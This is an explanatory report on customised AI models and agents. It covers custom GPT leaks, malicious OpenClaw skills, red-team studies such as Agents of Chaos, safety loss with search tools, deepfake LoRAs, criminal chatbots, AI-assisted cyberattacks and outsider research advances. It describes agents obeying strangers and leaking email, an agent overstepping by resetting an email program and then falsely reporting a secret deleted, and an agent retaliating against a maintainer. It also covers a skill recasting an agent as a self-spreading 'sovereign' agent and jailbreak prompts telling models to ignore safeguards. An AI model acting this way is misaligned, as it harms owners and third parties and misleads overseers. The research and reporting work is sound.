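OpenAI's custom GPTs were the first widely used product of this kind. Users built them by writing instructions for ChatGPT, with the option of attaching files and tools, and they ran on OpenAI's servers. Users created more than 3 million in two months, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* (January 2024), though that total includes any they tried once and abandoned.

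Companies kept using custom GPTs. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that weekly users of custom GPTs and Projects, a related feature, had grown about 19-fold since the start of the year. About 20% of messages from customers on the Enterprise plan used one or the other. The bank BBVA regularly used more than 4,000 GPTs. These figures are better evidence of use than the 3 million figure, although the growth multiple doesn't show how many users there were.

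OpenAI is withdrawing custom GPTs, and Koumpouras (2026), in *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά*, gives the retirement date as 11 December 2026. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the change affects all ChatGPT plans, though details may vary between them, and directs builders to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. Google's equivalent, Gems, will start to disappear in March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*. Builders will therefore have to move their instructions to newer formats, some of which let the model take more actions.

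The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, though this figure doesn't show how many people were using them. Chinese companies including Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, while the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies and banks.

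Interest in OpenClaw has since fallen. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that weekly downloads peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and were back to their pre-boom level by the end of August. New GitHub stars fell from about 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week, while Hermes Agent, a rival, was gaining nearly 9,000 a week.

Download counts may exaggerate both the boom and the decline, because every update makes existing users download the program again. OpenClaw published 106 stable versions in 230 days and then none for almost seven weeks, so some of the fall could reflect fewer updates. Suppliers also affect who can afford an agent. Huxiu reports that Anthropic barred people from running OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, which doubled costs for those who switched to paying per use. However, version 2.0 offers to connect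 to such subscriptions.

OpenClaw still attracts volunteers. By the project's own count, version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new. Agents may have written some of their code, since Steinberger has complained about bulk AI-generated submissions.

### What custom GPTs leaked

Builders of custom GPTs often attached private documents, assuming that users would see only the answers. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) tested this assumption using descriptive data on 651,022 GPTs, and examined 11,820 data flows and 1,466 responses more closely. It identified five routes by which attached files could leak. The most serious involved Code Interpreter, a built-in tool that runs programs. When a builder switched it on, outsiders could download the original files in 95.95% of attempts. Of the leaked files, 28.8% were copyrighted, including digital copies of books from major publishers and internal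 material from a listed company.

Instructions leaked too. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) describes how researchers used specially written prompts to extract the instructions of top-ranked GPTs in each category of OpenAI's store. For most builders this would be a small loss, since a competitor could write similar instructions in an afternoon. Leaked files are a bigger problem, and a builder who switched on Code Interpreter to draw charts had little reason to suspect that it also exposed their files.

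### Malicious skills

Skill marketplaces created a more direct danger, because a skill can run code on the owner's computer. In late January 2026 the security company Koi began to audit the ClawHub marketplace. It found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious, and named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that a later scan by Bitdefender found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

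Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. The attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. They tried to steal browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to AI services and remote computers. Some skills showed the owner a fake error message with instructions to paste in a command, which installed the malware.

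Hand checks give much lower numbers. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, confirmed 76 malicious skills, but its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Attackers often republish the same skill under a new name, and the study counted each copy separately. None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill, and attackers' fake downloads make that hard to estimate.

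*MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. In 86.3% of them, an apparently useful task required the user or agent to install a malicious "prerequisite". Most were therefore ordinary malware delivered in a new way. A few had no equivalent in older software. One of these rewrote the agent's prompt to describe the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" that should spread itself and gain influence on other platforms.

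Scanners miss many malicious skills because the harmful part may be a written instruction rather than code. In the *MalSkillBench* tests, 93.2% of the skills that Snyk Agent Scan flagged were malicious, but it caught only 28.7% of all the malicious skills. At that rate, it would have left more than 800 of the 1,184 ClawHavoc skills on the marketplace. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) argues that reviewers need to examine a skill's purpose and where it sends data, as well as its code.

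### Attacks on working agents

Some owners also leave their agents open to the internet. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites press reports that 63% of internet-connected OpenClaw installations had no authentication, so a stranger who found one might be able to give it orders. The figure covers only installations that outsiders can reach, which may exclude agents on home computers behind a router. According to the same reports, 26% of 31,000 skills had exploitable flaws. Those flaws are mostly a different problem from ClawHavoc, since a careless author can write a vulnerable skill without meaning harm.

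The best-known test of whole agents is *Agents of Chaos*. In early 2026 Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts and a shared chat service, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

Many of the attacks needed no technical skill. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and asked an agent he did not own for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him details of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details.

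In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it reset its owner's email program after the researcher approved a more drastic step. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the email program, and he still had the secret he was not supposed to see.

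These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and say they did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They gave the agents unrestricted power to run commands, which a careful owner would not do, but ran them on isolated machines, so mistakes could not damage anyone's personal files. The agents resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge the sender of an email.

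The agents showed little initiative, and the danger in this experiment came from agents obeying the wrong person rather than pursuing plans of their own. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work alone, and people started most of their actions. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling partly explain this, but the agents did not become noticeably more independent after an update.

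*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers more than 1,200 rounds of attack on OpenClaw and five related products. The agents often treated requests to map a network or list running programs as routine troubleshooting, although an intruder would start with the same steps. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 found a similar weakness.

### How search tools weaken refusals

An agent can also become less safe without any attacker. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on harmful and prejudiced requests. Each model answered first on its own, then with Wikipedia search, and then with web search. The researchers also tested versions of the four open-weight models with their safeguards removed. The table shows how often each model refused the 250 harmful tasks in SafeArena. The margins of error range from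 4 to 12 percentage points.

| Model | Alone | With Wikipedia | With web search | Stripped version, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 24% |
| Mistral 0.3-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | – |

Search lowered refusals in every model, but only Llama's and Mistral's refusal rates came close to those of their stripped versions. Document retrieval of the kind companies use for their manuals lowered Llama's refusals more than search did, from 82% to 36%, which was below the stripped version's 54%.

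Some of the study's other comparisons are less alarming than they look. Llama refused 80% of one set of questions about social bias when alone, 50% with Wikipedia and 74% when stripped. Stripping barely affected these refusals, so a rate below the stripped version's does not mean much. One question was whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and a model that looks up the figures and answers may be doing what the user wanted. Fewer refusals also did not always mean more harmful answers. On another set of harmful requests, Llama with document retrieval refused less often than its stripped version, yet an AI grader rated its answers slightly safer.

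A single retrieved document caused most of the drop. Retrieving more documents, or more relevant ones, made little further difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarise lead the model to focus on completing a request instead of judging it. With web search, adding a reminder to consider safety raised Llama's refusal rate on SafeArena from 62% to 79%, but had no effect on Mistral's.

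Refusals fell less in larger models. With Wikipedia access, refusals on SafeArena fell by 58 points for a Gemma model with 1 billion weights and by 21 points for one with 27 billion. The much larger models of late 2026 may be affected even less, but nobody appears to have published a retest on them. A builder can test this on a small scale by trying the same harmful requests with the tools on and off.

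### The owner's risk and other people's

The owner of an agent risks stolen passwords, lost mail and unexpected bills. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his OpenClaw agent had made him a dating profile and was screening matches, though he had not explicitly asked it to. Owners at least choose to run an agent and can limit its permissions or switch it off.

Other people have no such choice. An agent may leak messages from anyone who has written to its owner, as happened with the nine emails in *Agents of Chaos*. Willison (2026) describes a case in which an account apparently run by an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

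Warnings during installation help only owners, and an owner who accepts the risk has less reason to reduce the danger to others. Restrictive default permissions and stricter checks on new skills would protect both owners and others. Shapira and colleagues leave open who should be held responsible for the harm when an agent obeys someone other than its owner.

### What these agents add

The evidence of benefit comes mostly from the companies that sell the tools. In an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers at nearly 100 businesses, 75% said AI had let them take on tasks they could not do before, such as automating spreadsheets or designing custom GPTs and agents, according to DIGIT. The workers were judging their own abilities, and the question covered AI in general. Independent evidence is narrower. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* found that access to Wikipedia, which weakened refusals, also raised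 Llama's average score on factual questions from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

These agents don't change the underlying model, so their effect is mostly what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect. Someone who cannot program can have an agent write, run and correct a script, and repeat the job every morning. Through skills, one person's improvements also reach thousands of others, and ClawHavoc spread the same way.

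In February 2026, OpenClaw was still hard to install. Shapira and colleagues often had to step in during setup, and sometimes needed a separate coding agent to fix problems. Version 2.0 removed much of that difficulty, but it leaves OpenClaw's sandbox off by default. The sandbox isolates untrusted code from the rest of the computer, and beginners can now install the agent without learning what a sandbox is or turning it on.

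## Reports of actual misuse

Evidence of real misuse comes from groups that each observe a different part of it. AI companies report on customers they have caught and banned. Security agencies investigate break-ins, police search the computers they seize, and journalists and academics look through public websites and criminal forums.

It is hard to tell whether a criminal used a modified model. A closed model's developer has an account, a payment record and a log of requests for each customer, and can ban anyone it catches. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves the developer no such records. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that such an attacker can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and capable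 attackers may avoid them because of that monitoring. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* therefore treats Anthropic's figures as a likely underestimate.

Traces on a victim's network rarely reveal which model an attacker used. They can show that requests arrived too fast for a person to have typed them, and sometimes which program sent them. But the same program can often work with many models, and the records that would identify the model are on the attacker's side.

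Counts of known cases can't show whether criminals prefer closed or open-weight models. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with each kind. If companies detect 40 of the attacks with closed models, and investigators can name the model in only five of the attacks with open-weight ones, closed models will look eight times as popular.

### Sexual images of real people and children

The clearest harm from customised models is sexual imagery, because many of the models are public and are named after the people they depict. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, in data up to December 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 80% of the models were LoRA add-ons.

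The researchers also hand-labelled more than 15,000 models built on two popular open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of these were designed to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. The table shows how common such deepfake models were on each site.

| Base model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
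| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Flux came out in August 2024, and the number of celebrity-likeness models uploaded to Civitai jumped the same month. Flux's developer had supplied a better image generator that was cheap to adapt, and hobbyists customised it to depict particular people.

Not all of these models are meant for sexual images. Civitai's rules forbade showing real people in a suggestive context, so uploaders who intended such use had a reason to hide it. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but 14 of the 100 most downloaded depicted adult film performers. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows how many images people made with the downloaded models.

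Most uploaders were occasional contributors. Of 2,804 accounts, half had shared a single celebrity model, while one had shared 975. Tips for all the models came to about $1,500, or 4 cents per model, so they can have motivated few uploaders. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The publication Indicator describes two Australian creators of adult content who found a model of themselves on the site.

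A general image generator may be able to produce nudity and the faces of film stars, but it cannot reproduce a classmate or colleague it has never been trained on. A LoRA, a small add-on to the model, adds that person's face. According to the guides that Hawkins and colleagues examined, training a LoRA can take as little as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end gaming computer has. The person who trains it can then share it for others to use with their own models, which CyberScoop compares to gamers sharing modifications.

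These add-ons therefore differ from the repackaged language models that make up much of Hugging Face and add no abilities to the originals. They also cause harm without frontier abilities. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before these add-ons existed, but each picture took skill and time, whereas a finished add-on can produce any number of them. Closed image services usually have filters against this, but users can switch off such filters in a model on their own computer.

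Fewer figures are available on models that produce sexual images of children. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removed roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, which suggests that a platform can enforce a rule when it tries. But offenders also share models elsewhere. In July 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, described a model that offenders could download for free to produce new images of a real girl whom police had rescued from abuse about a decade earlier.

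Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Such surveys don't show which tools were used, and many pupils may have used a ready-made "nudify" app, which needs no add-on for a particular person.

In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban models of real people. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, and it removed some of the models after journalists asked about them.

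Other such tools were still on Hugging Face a year later. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, an investigation from June 2026, found one user hosting more than a dozen LoRA add-ons explicitly meant for making fake nudes of political figures. The targets included sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The file names showed that the add-ons were for use with BigLust, a model used mainly to make pornography. None of the add-ons had an age check. Hugging Face did not respond to the journalists before publication.

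The law has focused on the images rather than the tools used to make them. Sharing non-consensual sexual images is illegal in both the United States and Britain, and making them is illegal in Britain and some American states. In June neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools, though Britain had passed one that had not yet taken effect. Such a ban would let the authorities pursue uploaders, who can be found because they advertise their models, whereas most of the images stay private.

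### Criminal chatbots

Hacking is harder to judge, partly because criminals mislead one another about what they are selling. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and trained it on data about malware. SlashNext got it to write a persuasive email meant to trick a company into paying a false invoice. The seller closed the service in August, after the journalist Brian Krebs named him, but others were already advertising similar products, such as FraudGPT.

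Security researchers doubted that most of these products were new models. Trend Micro, another security company, looked into them that summer and found little proof that several of them existed. It suspected that others passed customers' requests to ChatGPT with a prompt designed to get round its refusals. In 2025 Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and both relied on standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

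Relabelled models can still write phishing emails, so they may be useful to their buyers. But there are far fewer distinct tools than products. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 malicious services that identified only eight underlying models.

Some criminals use models without safeguards. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to such models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and detailed instructions for building their own substitutes for WormGPT. The researchers also traced 52 websites to uncensored models. One of them, the companion service Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. In October 2024 404 Media reported that a hacker had stolen the site's data. Such data give outsiders a rare direct view of what people ask a model,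 and in this case they reportedly included prompts describing child sexual abuse.

By July 2026, underground markets were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Better open-weight models may undercut this trade. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios in June that criminals could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own versions of the tools they used to buy. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said, however, that many of the AI-made exploits and malware in real attacks were not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

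### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks. These scaffolds let a model carry out the stages of a break-in and were designed for testing defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

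The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models hosted by others. Both routes help attackers avoid the checks on an ordinary customer account, but only the first depends on open weights. The agency did not say how many attacks used each route, or whether anyone had retrained the open models or removed their safeguards.

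The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. The frameworks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without such tools, and they adjusted immediately after a failed attempt. With them, attackers could steal an old password key within minutes, even if an organisation had left it exposed for years without losing it. The frameworks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might not be. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

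On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns against critical infrastructure, governments and law enforcement around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's prescribed term for AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI announced no arrests and named no victims or culprits. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

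The FBI's technical clues illustrate the attribution problem. Investigators can look for rapid bursts of requests, accounts created within seconds of one another, and the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to a website. These clues point to the scaffold but don't identify the model, and an attacker can change the label.

The best-documented form of customisation in these attacks is the scaffold. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of press coverage, says that Artex came out in July as a free, open-source testing tool and that attackers were misusing it within weeks. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. A later search found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and professional testers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, but they don't need to know how to build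 the tool.

Official accounts also changed quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 3 November, British experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses. But such reports lag behind events, so they were a poor basis for concluding in early November that AI was making little difference.

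### Whether GLM-5.3 changed anything

GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview in some hacking tests, and by 6 October its weights had been public for more than a month. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, pointed out that day that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

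Lambert was answering warnings from people concerned with AI safety. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states had Mythos. Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers got the model. Lambert thought these predictions could now be checked against what had happened.

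The test was imperfect. Anthropic had given selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they had been using it to find software flaws for months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. Criminals with the same ability in April would have faced software in which nobody had yet fixed those flaws. GLM-5.3 may also be a weaker model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. A month is also little time for attackers to learn to use a new model, for victims to notice attacks and for investigators to publish their findings.

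A run of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, followed in what some people called "Black October". On 25 October, Lambert and Florian Brand asked in a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), whether they had been wrong. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revised part of his argument but largely stood by it. He said he was nervous, but emphasised that he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to those safety researchers who had described a new period of instability without exaggerating it.

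The new disclosures were only indirect evidence against him, because defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed, and nothing showed how many of these discoveries involved open models. An experiment published the same day was more relevant. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can work out what is wrong with the version people are still using.

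For each version of the Firefox browser, the Epoch AI researchers gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

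To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model had to combine a flaw revealed by a published fix with another that was not yet publicly known. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the setting. A beginner could not have afforded that. Somebody who obtained a finished set-up would pay only the $1,000 for each new version, or about $52,000 a year to keep up with weekly updates. They would not need a model with its safeguards removed either. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model stopped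 them.

Lambert thought the Firefox result supported part of his case, because a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then use the stolen files. That is true, but criminals already know how to do both. Ament and colleagues made no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. They recommended keeping fixes private until users can install them, and releasing them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and ships in the next, an attacker who needs two days still has about five left.

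Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, argued in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that defenders could use the model too. The NCSC's November report lists cheap open models among the causes of the rise, which fits their view better than it fits Lambert's first post. The attacks were familiar and most were preventable, which also fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration. Nothing so far resembles the disaster Wiblin described.

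### Biology

No public report appears to tie a biological attack to a modified model. The nearest case in the news involves Claude, a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a revelation in September 2026 that somebody had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. The case may have come to light partly because Claude's use is monitored, since no company would have seen the same requests to a private model.

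The absence of attacks is weak evidence about rare disasters. If modified models created a 10% chance of a biological disaster every year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be 0.9³, or 73%. Even five years without one would rule out only yearly risks above about 45%, at 95% confidence. Open-weight models have also improved so much that the early years provide little evidence about the risk today.

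Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* suggests that doctors and virus researchers rarely use their knowledge to murder because the long training that gives them the skill also instils an ethical code. A person who gets the same advice from a model skips that training, which is another reason past experience may mislead. But they also miss the years of laboratory practice, and in the 2025 trial, access to a model gave novices no clear benefit in laboratory work.

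## Where advances toward general intelligence have come from

Customised models might also bring artificial general intelligence closer. The usual argument is that the many people who tune models and build agents try far more ideas than a few laboratories can, and some of those ideas may turn out to be important. The historical record can be used to test this argument, because it often shows who published a method first and who used it later.

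What counts as an advance toward general intelligence depends partly on how the term is defined. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and how much it has practised. A model tuned to sort insurance claims slightly increases the share of valuable work that machines can do, but it is no advance by Chollet's measure because its skill came from training examples, not from more efficient learning.

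Builders could contribute directly, by inventing methods that improve general models, or indirectly, by supplying the laboratories with money, data, staff or competition.

### A public contest and the Muon optimiser

The best-known method to reach leading models from outside the big laboratories is Muon, an optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's training errors into changes to its weights, and most developers had long used one called AdamW. In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan started a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Contestants started from code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that they had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes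 20 seconds. At $3 per processor-hour, a run cost $18 at the start and now costs 93 cents, so hobbyists could afford to enter.

Jordan set a record with Muon in October 2024 that improved training speed by 35%. Like older optimisers, Muon starts from a matrix G of proposed changes to one of the model's weight matrices, averaged over recent steps. Any such matrix splits into three parts:

G = U S Vᵀ

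U and V contain the directions in which the weights could move, and S contains the strength of each. A few directions usually dominate. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal to 1, so the update becomes approximately UVᵀ, and weak directions count about as much as strong ones. Jordan and his collaborators speculate that the weak directions matter for learning.

Finding U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales G so that every strength lies between 0 and 1, then applies a polynomial five times, which changes each strength x to:

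φ(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. The final value is only roughly 1, but training tolerates errors of about 0.3. Jordan reports in *Muon optimizer* that the method makes more than 30% better use of training examples and takes less than 3% more time.

Other researchers had tried similar updates since 2015, but in a 2022 study a well-tuned standard optimiser did better. Jordan's group found a faster way to compute the update and tested it in a way others could trust. Researchers had published many optimisers that they said beat AdamW but that nobody adopted, and Jordan blamed badly tuned baselines. In the contest, anyone who could tune AdamW well enough to match Muon could have taken the record by switching back. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon.

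A contest on a small model could not show whether Muon would work on a large one. Jordan listed this as an open question, which the Chinese company Moonshot then answered. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added a standard method of limiting the growth of the weights, adjusted the size of the updates, and trained a model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens. It then used Muon, with a further fix for unstable training, for Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights released in July 2025. NVIDIA lists Z.ai's GLM-5 as another model trained with Muon. PyTorch, a free library that most researchers use for training, now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

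Muon's benefit at that scale is less certain. *Muon*, a set of research notes, summarises a 2025 comparison by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, who tuned the rival optimisers more carefully. Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on models of up to 520 million weights but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, and the trend suggested it would have no advantage above 7 billion. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports more favourable results, with Muon matching or beating AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion weights. Muon's lead grew when the model processed more text before each update.

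Muon therefore supports the claim that outsiders can improve frontier methods. These outsiders lacked a big laboratory's budget, but they had similar training. Jordan was a professional researcher, and several of his collaborators had worked on the mathematics of optimisers for years.

### Discoveries on forums

Hobbyists have a better claim to a method for handling longer texts. In June 2023 a pseudonymous developer called kaiokendev found a way to make Meta's Llama models, trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, handle 8,192. These models encode each token's position as a rotation, and positions past 2,048 produce rotations they have never met in training. kaiokendev shrank the positions to fit the familiar range:

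m′ = m × 2,048 / 8,192

Token 8,000 then has the position of token 2,000, and a little fine-tuning adapts the model to the closer spacing. A Reddit user improved on the idea, which led to a research paper on a method called YaRN. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use YaRN to handle long texts.

It is unclear whether kaiokendev had any professional training. Meta's researchers found the basic trick independently and published it within days, so the laboratories would probably have had it at about the same time even without the forum.

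The players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure built on GPT-3, were much more clearly non-experts. In July 2020, some of them noticed that a character did arithmetic better when they told it to work step by step. Google researchers published systematic tests of this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, in January 2022, and laboratories later trained models to reason this way without being asked. There is no evidence that Google got the idea from the players, but the players' discovery suggests that large numbers of users are good at discovering what an existing model can do, which takes curiosity and many attempts but no computing budget.

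### A tiny network that solves puzzles

Very small networks sometimes beat large models on a narrow kind of reasoning. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million weights. It solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower despite having more than 10,000 times as many weights.

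*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, describes how the network stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The contest gave its top award to the paper on this network.

This was an impressive result for such a small network, but it is weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence. The network can't read or hold a conversation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes the network's heavy use of data augmentation, which means training on many altered copies of each puzzle. The network also learns a separate label for every puzzle, so it needs retraining before it can attempt a new one.

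General models soon overtook the Tiny Recursive Model. OpenAI's o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, but by November 2026 the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. No public evidence connects that rise to the Tiny Recursive Model. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is also a professional, at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montréal. Her work shows that an expert can test an original idea without a frontier lab's budget, but it doesn't show that amateurs are advancing the frontier.

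### Agents that run the experiments

Karpathy's autoresearch, a small free program from March 2026, requires less of its user. The user writes instructions in ordinary English, and an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and tests how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, undoes it if not, and then tries something else. The program can run about a hundred experiments overnight on one processor.

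Karpathy reported that an agent tried about 700 changes to training code in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (about 11%). The agent had experimented on a smaller model, so the improvements carried over to at least one larger size. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, which makes the gain more impressive.

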